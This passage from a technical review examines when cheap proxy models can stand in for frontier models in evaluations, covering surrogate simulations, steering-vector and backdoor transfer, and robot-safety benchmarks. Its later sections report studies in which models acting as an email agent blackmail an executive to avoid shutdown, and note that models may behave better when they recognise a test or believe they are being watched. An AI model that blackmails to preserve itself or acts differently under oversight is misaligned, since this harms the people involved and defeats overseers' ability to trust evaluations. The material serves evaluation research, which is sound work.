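All three surrogates passed the test on unseen inputs, where many validations stop. The two histogram surrogates failed the next level of testing for different reasons. For the version with bin centres, the training data did contain inputs close to those from running populations, but GPT had moved in response to the training inputs and tended to stay still on the new ones. None of the 36 inputs in the check had adequate support.

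For the version with bin edges, every input from the running populations had an exact match in the training data, but GPT's responses to the most similar training inputs often disagreed with one another. The average total variation distance between those responses was at least 0.35 on 64% of 1,430 inputs, and only 5% of the inputs had adequate support. The cause is unclear. The features may have left out something that mattered, the samples may have been too small, or the model behind the API may have changed.

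The surrogate for the summary failed in a narrower way. GPT mostly stayed still when its peers formed two exactly balanced groups on opposite sides, but it moved when the imbalance was only 2%. A surrogate that averages over similar inputs blurs such a sharp change. The original version predicted a chance of staying of about 4% to 24% on inputs from running populations where GPT always moved. The researchers added a rule that treats nearly balanced inputs separately, froze the new version, and compared both versions with 44 new GPT runs.

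The repair reduced the average error in the probability of staying by 0.061 and in how often the agents moved by 0.057. For the final alignment, which runs from 0 to 1, the average error fell by only 0.013, and in some conditions the errors grew. This is evidence that the new version is better than the old one, but not that either is close enough to replace GPT, because the researchers did not test the remaining error against a tolerance. The comparison took 55,600 calls, the same number as 33 full runs with 17 agents, so a surrogate like this saves calls overall only for someone who needs many runs.

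### A market without language-model traders

*Staged Semantic Distillation* (Niu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced agents that reason in free text in TwinMarket, a simulated stock market where 200 agents trade ten Chinese industry indices. In the original simulation, DeepSeek's chat model plays every agent. Each day, an agent requests news and market indicators, summarises the indicators and writes an analysis. Then, in each of five rounds, it writes a rationale and places a buy or sell order. One run of 102 trading days takes 203,100 model calls and about 93 minutes.

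The researchers recorded one such run and used it to train a "student", a small neural network with 13.2 million parameters, to imitate the language model, which they call the teacher:

1. A text encoder converts every recorded text into a vector of 1,024 numbers. This happens once, before training.
2. The student learns to predict the vector for each stage, such as the day's analysis, from what the agent could see at that stage. It also learns to predict whether the agent buys or sells.
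3. In the simulation, the student passes its own vectors on to later stages and rounds. It never reads or writes text.

Once trained, the student makes no calls to a language model and repeats the 102 days in about two minutes. Its training data are a full run of the original, so it saves time and model calls only on later runs.

### The ratio R

The recorded action is a poor standard by itself, because the teacher chooses partly at random and might have acted differently in the same situation. The researchers therefore returned to the first round of each day in the test period and had the teacher decide again, 20 times per situation. They define

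R = student's agreement with the recorded actions / teacher's agreement with them when it decides again.

Each agreement is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of recorded buys matched and the share of recorded sells matched. The denominator plays the same role as self-distance. The researchers made the comparison once with the recorded analysis as input, and once with the teacher and the student each producing a new analysis first, which is closer to how the student works in the simulation.

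| First-round decisions | Recorded analysis | New analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's agreement with recorded actions | 0.937 | 0.786 |
| Student's agreement with recorded actions | 0.910 | 0.725 |
| R | 97.1% | 92.3% |
| R of a constant guess | 53.4% | 63.6% |

A student that always bought, or always sold, would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an R of 53.4% or 63.6%. This floor is higher when the teacher is less consistent. The student's agreement above 0.5 is 94% of the teacher's with the recorded analysis and 79% with a new one.

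R can also exceed 100%. Suppose the teacher buys 60% of the time in half of all situations and sells 60% of the time in the other half. When it decides again, it repeats its earlier action with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A student that always takes the teacher's more common action matches the record 60% of the time, so its R is 115%. But the student doesn't reproduce the teacher's variation within each situation, and the total variation distance between them is 0.4. A stricter comparison divides by the match rate of the best fixed choice in each situation. The researchers estimate that the student reaches 96.0% and 87.4% on this measure.

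Niu and colleagues state that R is a diagnostic, not a claim of equivalence. It covers only the first round of each day because they did not have the teacher repeat later rounds. DeepSeek also does not let users fix the model version behind its API, but a partial repeat four days later changed the teacher's self-agreement by less than half a point, so the version is probably a minor concern here.

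The student also produces a probability of buying, which the researchers compared with how often the teacher bought in its 20 repeats. With the recorded analysis, the average total variation distance was between 0.079 and 0.097 (95% interval), and the student and teacher had the same most likely action in 93% of situations. With a new analysis, the distance was 0.219 and the most likely actions matched in 77% of situations. The Brier score, here the average squared difference between the two probabilities, rose from 0.033 to 0.082.

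These scores overstate how well the student matches the teacher in the main simulations, where the student always takes the action it gives the higher probability. The distance between a fixed choice and the teacher's distribution is 1 minus the teacher's probability of that choice. Averaged over situations, this is about 1 minus the student's agreement with the recorded actions, or roughly 0.27 with a new analysis. That is 27 times the one-step distance used to derive the bound of 0.63 after 100 steps.

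### Training on its own history

During training, the student can use the teacher's recorded vectors as history. In the simulation, it has only the imperfect vectors it produced earlier, and it may respond badly to their errors if it was never trained with such errors in its history. The researchers therefore replaced part of the recorded history with the student's own outputs during training, with a probability of 0.5 for the day's analysis and 0.35 for earlier rationales and actions.

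They then tested the students in two ways, both scored by agreement with the recorded actions. The one-step test gives the student the recorded history before each decision, while the self-fed test gives it its own output from earlier in the day.

| Training | One-step | Self-fed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method (mean of 5 students) | 0.831 | 0.778 |
| Never trained on its own history (1 student) | 0.814 | 0.719 |
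| History vectors taken from another agent (mean of 3) | 0.786 | 0.782 |
| History vectors all constant (mean of 3) | 0.791 | 0.784 |

Leaving out the student's own history lowers the score by less than 2 points in the one-step test and by about 6 in the self-fed test. In the one-step test, the student without its history also scores higher than the two students whose history vectors carry no relevant information, but in the self-fed test it scores clearly lower than both. An evaluator choosing among these three by one-step accuracy would therefore have picked the one that performs worst in the self-fed test.

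The same table weakens the paper's claim that the student preserves the content of the agents' texts. The student follows the teacher's decisions through the day as well with another agent's vectors, or with constants, as it does with the correct vectors. Niu and colleagues accept this for the self-fed test and conclude that the gain there comes from the training schedule, not the content.

The paper's evidence that the content of the analysis matters comes mainly from tests with the teacher's own analysis. Swapping in the analysis vector of an agent that traded the other way changed the student's decision in 65% of cases, compared with 13% for an agent that traded the same way. The student clearly uses the vector, but the vectors it produces add little. With its own analysis, the student's first-round accuracy is 0.725, no better than the 0.742 of a standard decision-tree method that receives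 no analysis. Yet the student's vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.943 to the teacher's, so comparing embeddings alone would suggest a close match.

### The market that the student produces

Finally, the researchers used the student model to run the whole market and compared daily returns. Excess kurtosis measures how common extreme moves are and is 0 for a normal distribution. Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns.

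| Market over 102 days, average of ten indices | Excess kurtosis | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents (one run) | 0.90 | 1.91% |
| Student, most likely action (three runs) | 0.68 | 1.57% |
| Student, actions drawn at random (three runs) | 0.12 | 1.40% |
| Variant of the student with a higher R (three runs) | 2.42 | 1.31% |
| Real market | 1.66 | 1.37% |

The variant in the fourth row has an R of 97.9% with the recorded analysis and 93.4% with a new analysis, slightly better than the main student. Its market has far more extreme moves than the original, so a higher R did not mean a more faithful simulation. Drawing actions from the student's probabilities should imitate a random teacher better than a fixed choice does, and it removed most of the extreme moves.

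The main student's kurtosis is fairly close to the original's, but this is weak evidence because the researchers chose this student partly for having the closest market statistics, and 86 of the 102 days were in its training data. Trading volume in its market is also only about a sixth of the original's, so it is a poor substitute for studying liquidity or the effect of large orders.

The researchers ran the student's market on the ten days kept for testing with 20 random seeds, which took 12 minutes. Volatility averaged 1.47% (with a standard deviation of 0.075 points across seeds), compared with 1.40% in the original. The student always does the same thing in the same situation, so the seeds change only the simulator's random numbers, and the spread leaves out variation from the language model's own choices.

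The size of that variation is unknown because the researchers have only one run of the original. Nobody can therefore tell whether a gap of 0.07 points in volatility is an error of the student or an ordinary difference between two runs. The comparison also falls short of the fourth level that Ezaki and colleagues describe, which requires new runs of the language model. Ten more runs of TwinMarket would take about two million calls and 16 hours. That is reasonable for someone who plans thousands of runs with the student, and it would allow an equivalence test on volatility, trading volume or whatever else the study is about.

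### Choosing a simulated user by price

Tests with simulated users contain a smaller feedback loop, because the simulated user reacts to what the assistant does. UserProxyBench (September 2026) picks the cheapest simulated user that reaches a required fidelity, and shows that this choice changes an assistant's score even when the assistant stays the same. A developer who switches to a cheaper simulated user between two versions of an assistant could therefore mistake the effect of the switch for an improvement in the assistant.

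Passing a fidelity threshold shows only that the cheap simulator is close to the reference it was compared with. If that reference is an expensive simulator, passing does not show that the cheap one resembles real people. Recorded conversations with real people are also a limited reference, because those people were responding to a particular assistant, and conversations with a new assistant will go differently.

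Picking the cheapest simulator that passes also favours candidates that passed by luck. If ten simulators are all slightly too inaccurate and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The evaluator should therefore test the chosen simulator again on new conversations. The evaluator should also set the tolerance on the assistant's score, since that is the result the developer will use.

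## Small analog models and rare safety behaviour

An evaluator usually has to choose a proxy from the cheap models that happen to be available. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that governments should require frontier developers to provide better ones. Any developer that releases a frontier model would also have to publish the weights of a small "analog" model, which outsiders could study in its place. The analog would have:

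- the same or a closely matching architecture
- the same training data and objectives
- further training by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one
- between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the frontier model.

The developer would release the analog one to three months after the frontier model. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget, and that most of this would go to training. An analog of that size would fall within the size limits for frontier models with 160 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. Their case depends on the claim that safety methods developed on small models reliably transfer to large ones.

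### Steering vectors that transfer between sizes

The best evidence for this claim comes from steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state as it runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, moved such vectors from one model to another of a different size:

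1. For 100,000 tokens, take each model's unembedding vector, the direction in its final state that makes that token more likely.
2. Find the matrix A that best maps the first model's vectors onto the second's, by least squares.
3. Multiply the first model's steering vector v by A, and add the result to the second model's state at some layer, with strength α:

new state = old state + the layer's usual update + α × A × v.

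Researchers took steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and applied them to the 8B model. Each test question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. In most cases, the probability of that answer changed with steering strength much as it did with the 8B model's own vector. Transferred vectors also reduced toxicity in GPT-2 models, usually about as much as each model's own vector did.

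Upadhyay and colleagues also cite a backdoor experiment by Oozeer, one of their co-authors. A vector from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters cut the trigger phrase's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5% in a 1.5B Qwen model and a 3B Llama model. That was within two percentage points of what those models' own vectors achieved.

The position paper goes beyond this evidence in saying that Lee and colleagues' method can translate "any steering vector". Lee and colleagues tested two model families, and in a third, Gemma 2, the token vectors were much less similar across sizes. The small models in the Llama experiments also had at least 12.5% as many parameters as the large one, well above the proposed limit of 5%.

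*VERS* (2026) describes a test at a more relevant size ratio. A steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters shortened the output of every larger Qwen3 model tested and reduced passages of doubt. The largest had 235 billion parameters, so the small model was 0.7% of its size. The paper also describes a tool that turns a model's internal state into a written explanation and then rebuilds the state from the text. This tool transferred less well. The rebuilt states captured 63% of the variation in the small model's states but only 33% to 39% in two larger models.

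These experiments show that an intervention can transfer, which doesn't mean the models behave alike. Suppose a vector reduces sycophantic answers by 10 points in both models, from 15% to 5% in the proxy and from 60% to 50% in the target. The intervention transfers perfectly, but the proxy's rate is 45 points below the target's both before and after. The proxy may also be no guide to how strongly to steer the target, since *VERS* had to tune the strength for each model. In the backdoor experiment, the larger models already responded to the trigger nearly every time, so it did not test whether a small model can reveal an unknown behaviour in a large one.

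An analog could therefore be useful for developing safety methods, provided that the developer then tests them on the frontier model. To estimate from the analog how often the frontier model misbehaves, researchers would need evidence that the two models' rates match.

### Compliance with harmful instructions

Today's cheap models often differ from frontier models in safety behaviour. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give a patient someone else's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated a standard code of medical ethics.

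The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. By family, the mean was 13.5% for Claude, 28.0% for Gemini, 36.9% for GPT, 63.4% for Qwen, 64.4% for Gemma and 80.7% for Llama. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, so choosing an open model from the target's developer doesn't eliminate the difference.

Nakao and Takemoto also fitted a regression to 45 of the open models. Larger and newer models had lower violation rates, and once the regression accounted for size and release date, model family explained almost none of the remaining variation. They call the family result suggestive because the data covered only four families. An analog would be nearly as new as its target but at most a twentieth of its size. If the pattern extends to analogs, they will comply with harmful instructions more often than their targets, unless distillation offsets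 the effect of their smaller size.

Later training can also make two closely related models behave differently. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts, and the medical version had a lower violation rate in only seven pairs. Upadhyay and colleagues include separate safety training for the analog in their cost estimate. The analog's refusals would then partly reflect that training rather than the frontier model's.

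### Blackmail in small and large models

In a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, frontier models acted as an email agent called Alex at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut Alex down and was having an affair. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a 2026 replication on seven smaller models, reports that several of the frontier models threatened to expose the affair, at rates of 80% to 96%. The replication used 100 runs per condition, with GPT-4o as the judge. A "permissive" version of the prompt added that all strategies were acceptable, including using personal information.

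| Model | Blackmail, standard prompt | Blackmail, permissive prompt | Mentions coercion, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 61% | 95% |
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 68% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4% | Not reported | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | Not reported | 29% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0% | 1% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The last column comes from a keyword search of the models' written reasoning, so it is only a rough measure.

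Model family clearly affects the blackmail rate, which is 18% for Ministral 8B and 0% for Llama 3 8B, a model of the same size. *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models*, a summary by the replication's author, concludes that rates vary by family and not by size. According to the full write-up, blackmail generally increases with scale, but training matters as much or more. The data support this more careful conclusion. Only the Llama and Qwen families appear at two sizes, and together their large models blackmailed in 7 of 200 runs and their small ones in none. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 1.5% of the time.

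Small open models misbehaved more than large ones in the robot benchmark, but in these two families the small models blackmailed less. The error from using a small model can therefore go in either direction, so an evaluator can't correct for size with a single rule.

A sequel, *From 8B to Frontier*, extended the experiment to 22 models and measured how much the blackmail rate fell when the prompt included an instruction not to jeopardise human safety.

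| Model | Standard prompt | With safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |

The first study found that safety instructions cut blackmail roughly in half in small models, and concluded that they work equally well at every scale. The sequel contradicts that conclusion and shows how a validated proxy can fail. On the standard prompt, the low-priced V4 Flash's blackmail rate is within 4 points of V4 Pro's, but with the safety instruction the gap is 54 points. An evaluator who tested the instruction only on V4 Flash would have concluded that it prevents most blackmail, but V4 Pro still blackmails in nearly two thirds of runs with the instruction.

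### A test for true analogs

Supporters of the proposal can fairly reply that none of these small models were analogs. Ministral 8B was not trained on the same data as Claude or GPT, or distilled from them. V4 Flash and V4 Pro share a name and a generation, but that does not establish that one was distilled from the other. The gaps show that evaluators shouldn't trust whichever small model is available, but they don't show how closely a purpose-built analog would match a frontier model.

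A direct comparison would settle whether a given analog is an adequate proxy for its target. A developer would train the analog to the proposed specification, and independent evaluators would choose the prompts, scoring rules and tolerance before seeing any results. They would then run the analog and the target on the same prompts with neutral, cautionary and permissive instructions, because the DeepSeek results show that a match under one set of instructions may not hold under another. They should also test an ordinary open model of the same size and age as the analog. If the analog is closer to the target than this model is, but still outside the tolerance, the special training helps but does not make the analog an adequate proxy.

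The comparison would not need many responses for common behaviours. Suppose both models violate the ethics code in 24% of responses and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. About 1,250 responses from each model, or roughly five to each of the 270 robot instructions, would give an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence. Regulators would need results from several developers and model generations before they could assume that analogs match their targets in general.

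### When closer distributions don't restore accuracy

Distillation trains a small model to produce an output distribution like a large model's, but a compression experiment from October 2026 suggests that similar output distributions only partly lead to similar behaviour. In *SemanticFold*, Liu and Huang (2026) modified Qwen3-1.7B by merging pairs of neighbouring internal states partway through the network, so that the later layers had less to process. They tested the original and several modified versions on 450 reasoning questions, measuring each version's accuracy and the KL divergence of its next-token distribution from the original model's.

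| Version | Average KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 34.4% |
| Trained adjustment, no merging | 0.097 | 34.9% |
| Merging, with the end of the prompt protected | 0.527 | 31.3% |
| Merging, with unmerged states left unadjusted | 1.281 | 28.9% |
| Full method | 1.404 | 29.8% |

Protecting the end of the prompt removed 62% of the full method's divergence but restored only 1.6 of the 4.7 points of lost accuracy. The 95% interval for that gain runs from −3.1 to 6.2 points, which is consistent with either no recovery or full recovery. The version with the smallest divergence regained the original accuracy. Divergence was therefore somewhat informative about accuracy, but not enough to replace measuring accuracy directly.

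Part of the reason is that Liu and Huang counted a model as correct if the right answer had the highest probability among the listed options. If a model prefers "yes" to "no" by 51% to 49%, moving 2 points of probability reverses its answer. If its probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 60%, its answer stays the same, although the total variation distance is 0.35. The bound that total variation distance places on score error applies to the average score of sampled responses, not to a model's single most likely answer.

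Another common measure, how well a model predicts fixed passages of text, was even more misleading. The model modified with the full method predicted these passages better than the original did, yet its accuracy on a separate set of reasoning questions was 5.2 points lower.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Most of the harmful behaviours in these experiments were common. Developers also worry about behaviours that occur once in thousands of responses, because a model may handle millions of requests. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a million responses would include about 1,000 cases.

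A proxy can be very close to its target and still miss rare safety behaviour. If the target shows the behaviour once in 1,000 responses and the proxy never does, the total variation distance between their response distributions can be as small as 0.001, yet no number of proxy runs would reveal the behaviour.

Evaluators can limit the rate by running the target itself. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

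p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n runs without a case, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The costs below use the earlier example of a coding session that costs $1.00 on a frontier model.

| Rate to rule out | Target runs needed, with no cases | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000 |
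| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $300,000 |

A single observed case raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,700 runs. The three models that never blackmailed in 100 runs could each have a true rate of up to 3%, which is the observed rate for Llama 3.1 70B. All of these bounds apply only to the prompts that the evaluator ran.

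Using a proxy doesn't avoid the need for many target runs. Suppose the evaluator knows that the proxy never shows the behaviour and wants to certify that the target's rate is within 0.001 of the proxy's. The evaluator must then show that the target's rate is below 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,000 target runs without a case. Those runs would establish the same limit without the proxy.

Certifying a proxy is harder still when the behaviour is uncommon but not absent. If the proxy and the target both show it in 1% of responses, an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points needs about 170,000 responses from each model for an 80% chance of passing. Measuring the target's rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes only about 38,000 responses.

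### Behaviour that needs frontier ability

A small model may also lack the ability that a behaviour requires. Upadhyay and colleagues' proposal has this weakness by design, because they intend analogs to be less capable than frontier models, partly to limit misuse.

In the blackmail experiments, Llama 3 8B produced incoherent text with the permissive prompt, so its score of 0% may reflect inability rather than restraint. The three small models tested with the threat of shutdown but no conflict over goals blackmailed in at most 1% of runs. DeepSeek Chat blackmailed in 24% of runs under the same condition, so an evaluator could have wrongly concluded from the small models alone that blackmail requires both pressures.

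Models that recognise a test are the most troublesome case for evaluators. In *From 8B to Frontier*, five recent Claude and GPT models blackmailed in at most 1% of runs in every condition. The study measured a rate of 91% for GPT-4.1 and cites 96% for the older Claude Opus 4. Better training may explain the drop, and Anthropic reports substantial progress in reducing the behaviour in the original scenarios. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in all 100 runs, and one reader suggested that the newest models behave well because they can tell they are being evaluated. The results can't distinguish the two explanations. The reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 might help, but OpenAI's API does not show it.

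The difference matters for choosing a proxy. Let a be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, t its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and u its rate in the others. The evaluator measures

a × t + (1 − a) × u.

Suppose a target model recognises the test in 95% of evaluation runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 20% of the rest. Its measured misbehaviour rate is 1%. If real work never looks like a test, its rate in use is 20%. A proxy that never recognises tests and misbehaves in 1% of runs would match the target exactly in the evaluation but underestimate its rate in use by 19 percentage points. Another proxy that never recognises tests but misbehaves in 20% of runs would fail validation by 19 points, even though it correctly predicts the target's rate in use.

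These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how the newest models would behave if they believed the scenario was real. Some evidence suggests that apparent oversight changes behaviour. GPT-4.1 blackmailed 24 points less often when the prompt said that a compliance team would review its actions than when it said that no human would. The difference for Ministral 8B was 17 points, so models below the frontier can also be sensitive to oversight. The researchers caution that models may simply treat the mention of a compliance team as an instruction to behave safely.

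### Conclusions about "AI" from weaker models

Many researchers use weaker models as proxies without saying so, by testing one model and drawing conclusions about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested.

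One study used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to measure how far the models tested in papers were from the frontier. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points below the best model available at the time of the evaluation, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Among papers published in 2026, 185 of 3,868 still relied on GPT-3.5 or an older model.

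The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with available full text give an evaluation date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may have used better models, or 180 days may be too short for many of the others, which would make the frontier at the time of testing look more advanced than it was.

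A gap in capability also doesn't make a paper's conclusion wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the evaluations with frontier models, so they don't know how many results would change. Readers often lack the information to judge this themselves. Of the papers with full text that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on.

For the audit, Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to classify the papers with GPT-5.4 mini but switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost about 7% as much per token. They checked it against 231 papers they had coded themselves, with a language model helping to settle disagreements. They then used its errors on those papers to correct the estimate for the full set. In the hand-coded papers, 53.2% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, close to the corrected estimate of 52.5% for the full set.

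## Evaluating the target with help from a surrogate

Gringras and Salahshoor used hand-coded papers to correct DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors, so its coding did not have to match their own exactly. An evaluator can treat a proxy the same way by running it on many items, running the target on a random sample of them, and using the target's results to correct the proxy's. The proxy doesn't have to match the target closely, because the conclusion depends on the target's own results.

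### The proxy's average plus a correction

Let f be the target's score on an item and g the proxy's. The evaluator runs the proxy on all N items and the target on n of them, chosen at random. The estimate of the target's average score is

average of g over all N items + average of (f − g) over the n paired items.

Suppose the proxy fails 21% of 20,000 items. On the 400 paired items, the target fails 78 and the proxy 86, a difference of −2 percentage points, so the estimate for the target is 19%. If the proxy were much worse, its average and the correction would change by the same amount in opposite directions. The estimate is therefore right on average for any proxy, and the choice of proxy affects only its precision:

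squared standard error = V(f)/N + V(f − g) × (1/n − 1/N),

where V is the variance across items. The first term is the error that would remain if the target had run on all N items. The second comes from having only n paired items, and it is small when the two models usually get the same score on the same item.

Suppose both models fail 20% of items. If they agree on 90% of items, f − g is 1 on 5% of them, −1 on another 5% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.10. With 20,000 items and 400 pairs, the results are:

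| Method | Standard error (points) | Target-only runs with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone, 400 items | 2.0 | 400 |
| With proxy, 98% agreement | 0.8 | About 2,800 |
| With proxy, 90% agreement | 1.6 | About 600 |
| With proxy, 68% agreement | 2.8 | About 200 |

Two models that each fail 20% of items independently agree on 68% of them by chance. Such a proxy makes the estimate worse, and at these failure rates a proxy helps only if it agrees with the target on more than 84% of items. The evaluator can avoid this by multiplying the proxy's scores by a weight in both parts of the estimate. The best weight is 0 for independent failures, which brings the standard error back to 2.0 points. At 90% agreement the best weight is about 0.7, and the standard error falls from 1.6 to 1.5 points. Statisticians call this family of methods prediction-powered inference.

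The proxy's runs also cost money. If a coding session costs $1.00 on the frontier model and 1.25 cents on the budget model, 400 target sessions and 20,000 proxy sessions cost $650. The same money would pay for 650 target sessions alone, which would give a slightly more precise estimate than the unweighted one at 90% agreement. Cutting the proxy sessions to 4,000 is more cost-effective, giving the precision of about 600 target sessions for $450. At 98% agreement, the original $650 combination gives the precision of about 2,800 target sessions.

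### Why a small distance is neither necessary nor sufficient

The two models with independent failures have the same failure rate, so the total variation distance between their overall results is 0, yet the proxy doesn't improve the paired estimate. The distance can also be 0 on every item. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of failing any given item. The proxy's failure probabilities then match the target's exactly, but knowing whether the proxy failed item 17 doesn't help predict whether the target will. An evaluator who could certify this match would use the proxy's 20,000 results as they are. The paired estimator can't make use of the match, because pairing helps only when some items are harder than others for both models. For the same reason, pairing doesn't help when an evaluation repeats one scenario many times, as the blackmail experiments did within each condition.

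Conversely, a proxy can be very useful even when it is far from its target. Suppose a judge rates responses from 1 to 10, and the proxy's rating is always 2 points below the target's on the same item. The proxy would fail any sensible equivalence test. But f − g is always 2, so its variance is 0 and a single paired item would be enough to remove the bias. If the target's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.075 with 400 target items alone and about 0.01 with the proxy's 20,000 items.

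The squared correlation r² is the right measure here, although it was a poor measure of whether a proxy's answers can replace the target's. With the best weight and many more proxy items than pairs, the squared standard error is 1 − r² times that of the target alone. At the median r² of 0.669 that Chlenski and colleagues found between open and closed models on BoolQ, the standard error of the target's average log-odds would be about 58% of that from the target alone.

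Raw agreement can mislead when failures are rare. If both models fail 1% of items independently, they agree on 98% of items, as in the example with a 20% failure rate, but here the proxy gives no information about which items the target fails. If the proxy never fails, f − g equals f, and the estimate is the same as without the proxy. The proxy therefore can't reduce the thousands of target runs needed to bound a rare behaviour unless it tends to show that behaviour on the same items as the target.

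### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

An evaluator rarely knows in advance how many paired items are enough. The natural solution is to add items until the confidence interval is narrow enough, but ordinary intervals, like ordinary tests, do not allow this. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a method whose intervals remain valid however often the evaluator checks them. It works on a fixed pool of N items:

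1. Before the evaluation, give every item a surrogate score, which is a guess at the target's score. The guess can come from a proxy or from any other source.
2. Draw an item that the target has not yet been scored on, with a known probability q, and obtain the target's true score.
3. Average the whole pool, using true scores for the items from earlier rounds and surrogate scores for all the others. Add (true score − surrogate score)/(N × q) for the new item. The result is the round's signal.
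4. Use the signal to test every possible value of the pool's true average, and discard the values that the evidence rules out.
5. Stop when the remaining values span less than the chosen width.

For example, the target has failed one of the first four items in a pool of ten, and the surrogate scores of the other six add up to 1.8, so the filled-in average is 0.28. The evaluator draws one of the six at random (q = 1/6), and its surrogate score is 0.3. If the target fails the item, the signal is 0.28 + 0.7 × 6/10 = 0.70, and if it passes, the signal is 0.28 − 0.3 × 6/10 = 0.10. A single signal is noisy, but the average signal over the six possible draws equals the pool's true failure rate. Dividing by q keeps this true when the evaluator draws some items more often than others.

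The test in step 4 uses an e-process, a running total that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping point if the hypothesis is true. The gambler's wealth in the behaviour-shift audit was an e-process for the hypothesis that two models are within a tolerance. This test has one gambler for each possible failure rate. The gambler betting against 15% puts half the money on the true rate being higher and half on it being lower. If the true rate is 15%, the signals average 15%, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is again at most α. The confidence interval consists of the rates whose gamblers have never reached that threshold, and the evaluator can stop at any time.

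An earlier method for the same task, Cer-Eval, lacks this protection. It uses the same results to sort items into groups and to compute its interval. In a simulation where intervals should have missed the true value at most 5% of the time, Cer-Eval's intervals missed it 16.1% of the time, while those from the methods based on e-processes missed it between 2.1% and 3.0%.

An evaluator who wants a conclusion about a wider population of items, and not only about the pool, also has to allow for chance in how the pool was drawn. *CELEUS* reserves half of the 5% error rate for this and widens the interval by

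√(ln 80 / 2N)

on each side. For the 115,700 MMLU questions in its experiments, that is 0.4 points. For a pool of fewer than about 3,500 items, however, this allowance alone is wider than the 5-point interval that the researchers aimed for, and no number of target runs can reduce it. GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, is far too small.

### Savings with six pairs of models

The researchers tested six pairs of open models on three benchmarks. Llama-3-8B served as the surrogate for Llama-3-70B, DeepSeek-67B, Mixtral-8×7B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The older Llama-2-7B served as the surrogate for Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-67B. The table gives the median number of items needed for an interval 5 points wide.

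| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | MMLU (academic knowledge) | AG News (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard e-process, random items | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| CELEUS without a surrogate | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |
| CELEUS choosing items with hidden knowledge of the errors | 2,698 | 1,923 | 4,238 |

The full method needed 54% to 62% fewer items than the standard e-process. Much of that saving has nothing to do with the small model, since the version without a surrogate already needed 37% to 46% fewer. Surrogate scores and guided selection together saved a further 18%, 37% and 30% on the three benchmarks. (The paper's introduction gives 10% to 23%, which doesn't match these counts.)

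These experiments also reduced the number of labels needed, but not the number of target runs. A label is the correct answer or judge's verdict used to score a response, and it can be expensive if a person has to provide it. The target had to run on the entire pool because the surrogate scores came from the target's own probabilities. The small model only helped choose which items to label, based on where its answers differed from the target's.

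For each pair, the researchers compared the number of MMLU labels with Cer-Eval's, using three random seeds:

| Surrogate | Target | CELEUS | Cer-Eval | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | 2,374 | 3,771 | 37% |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-70B | 2,799 | 3,771 | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-72B | 1,478 | 2,349 | 37% |
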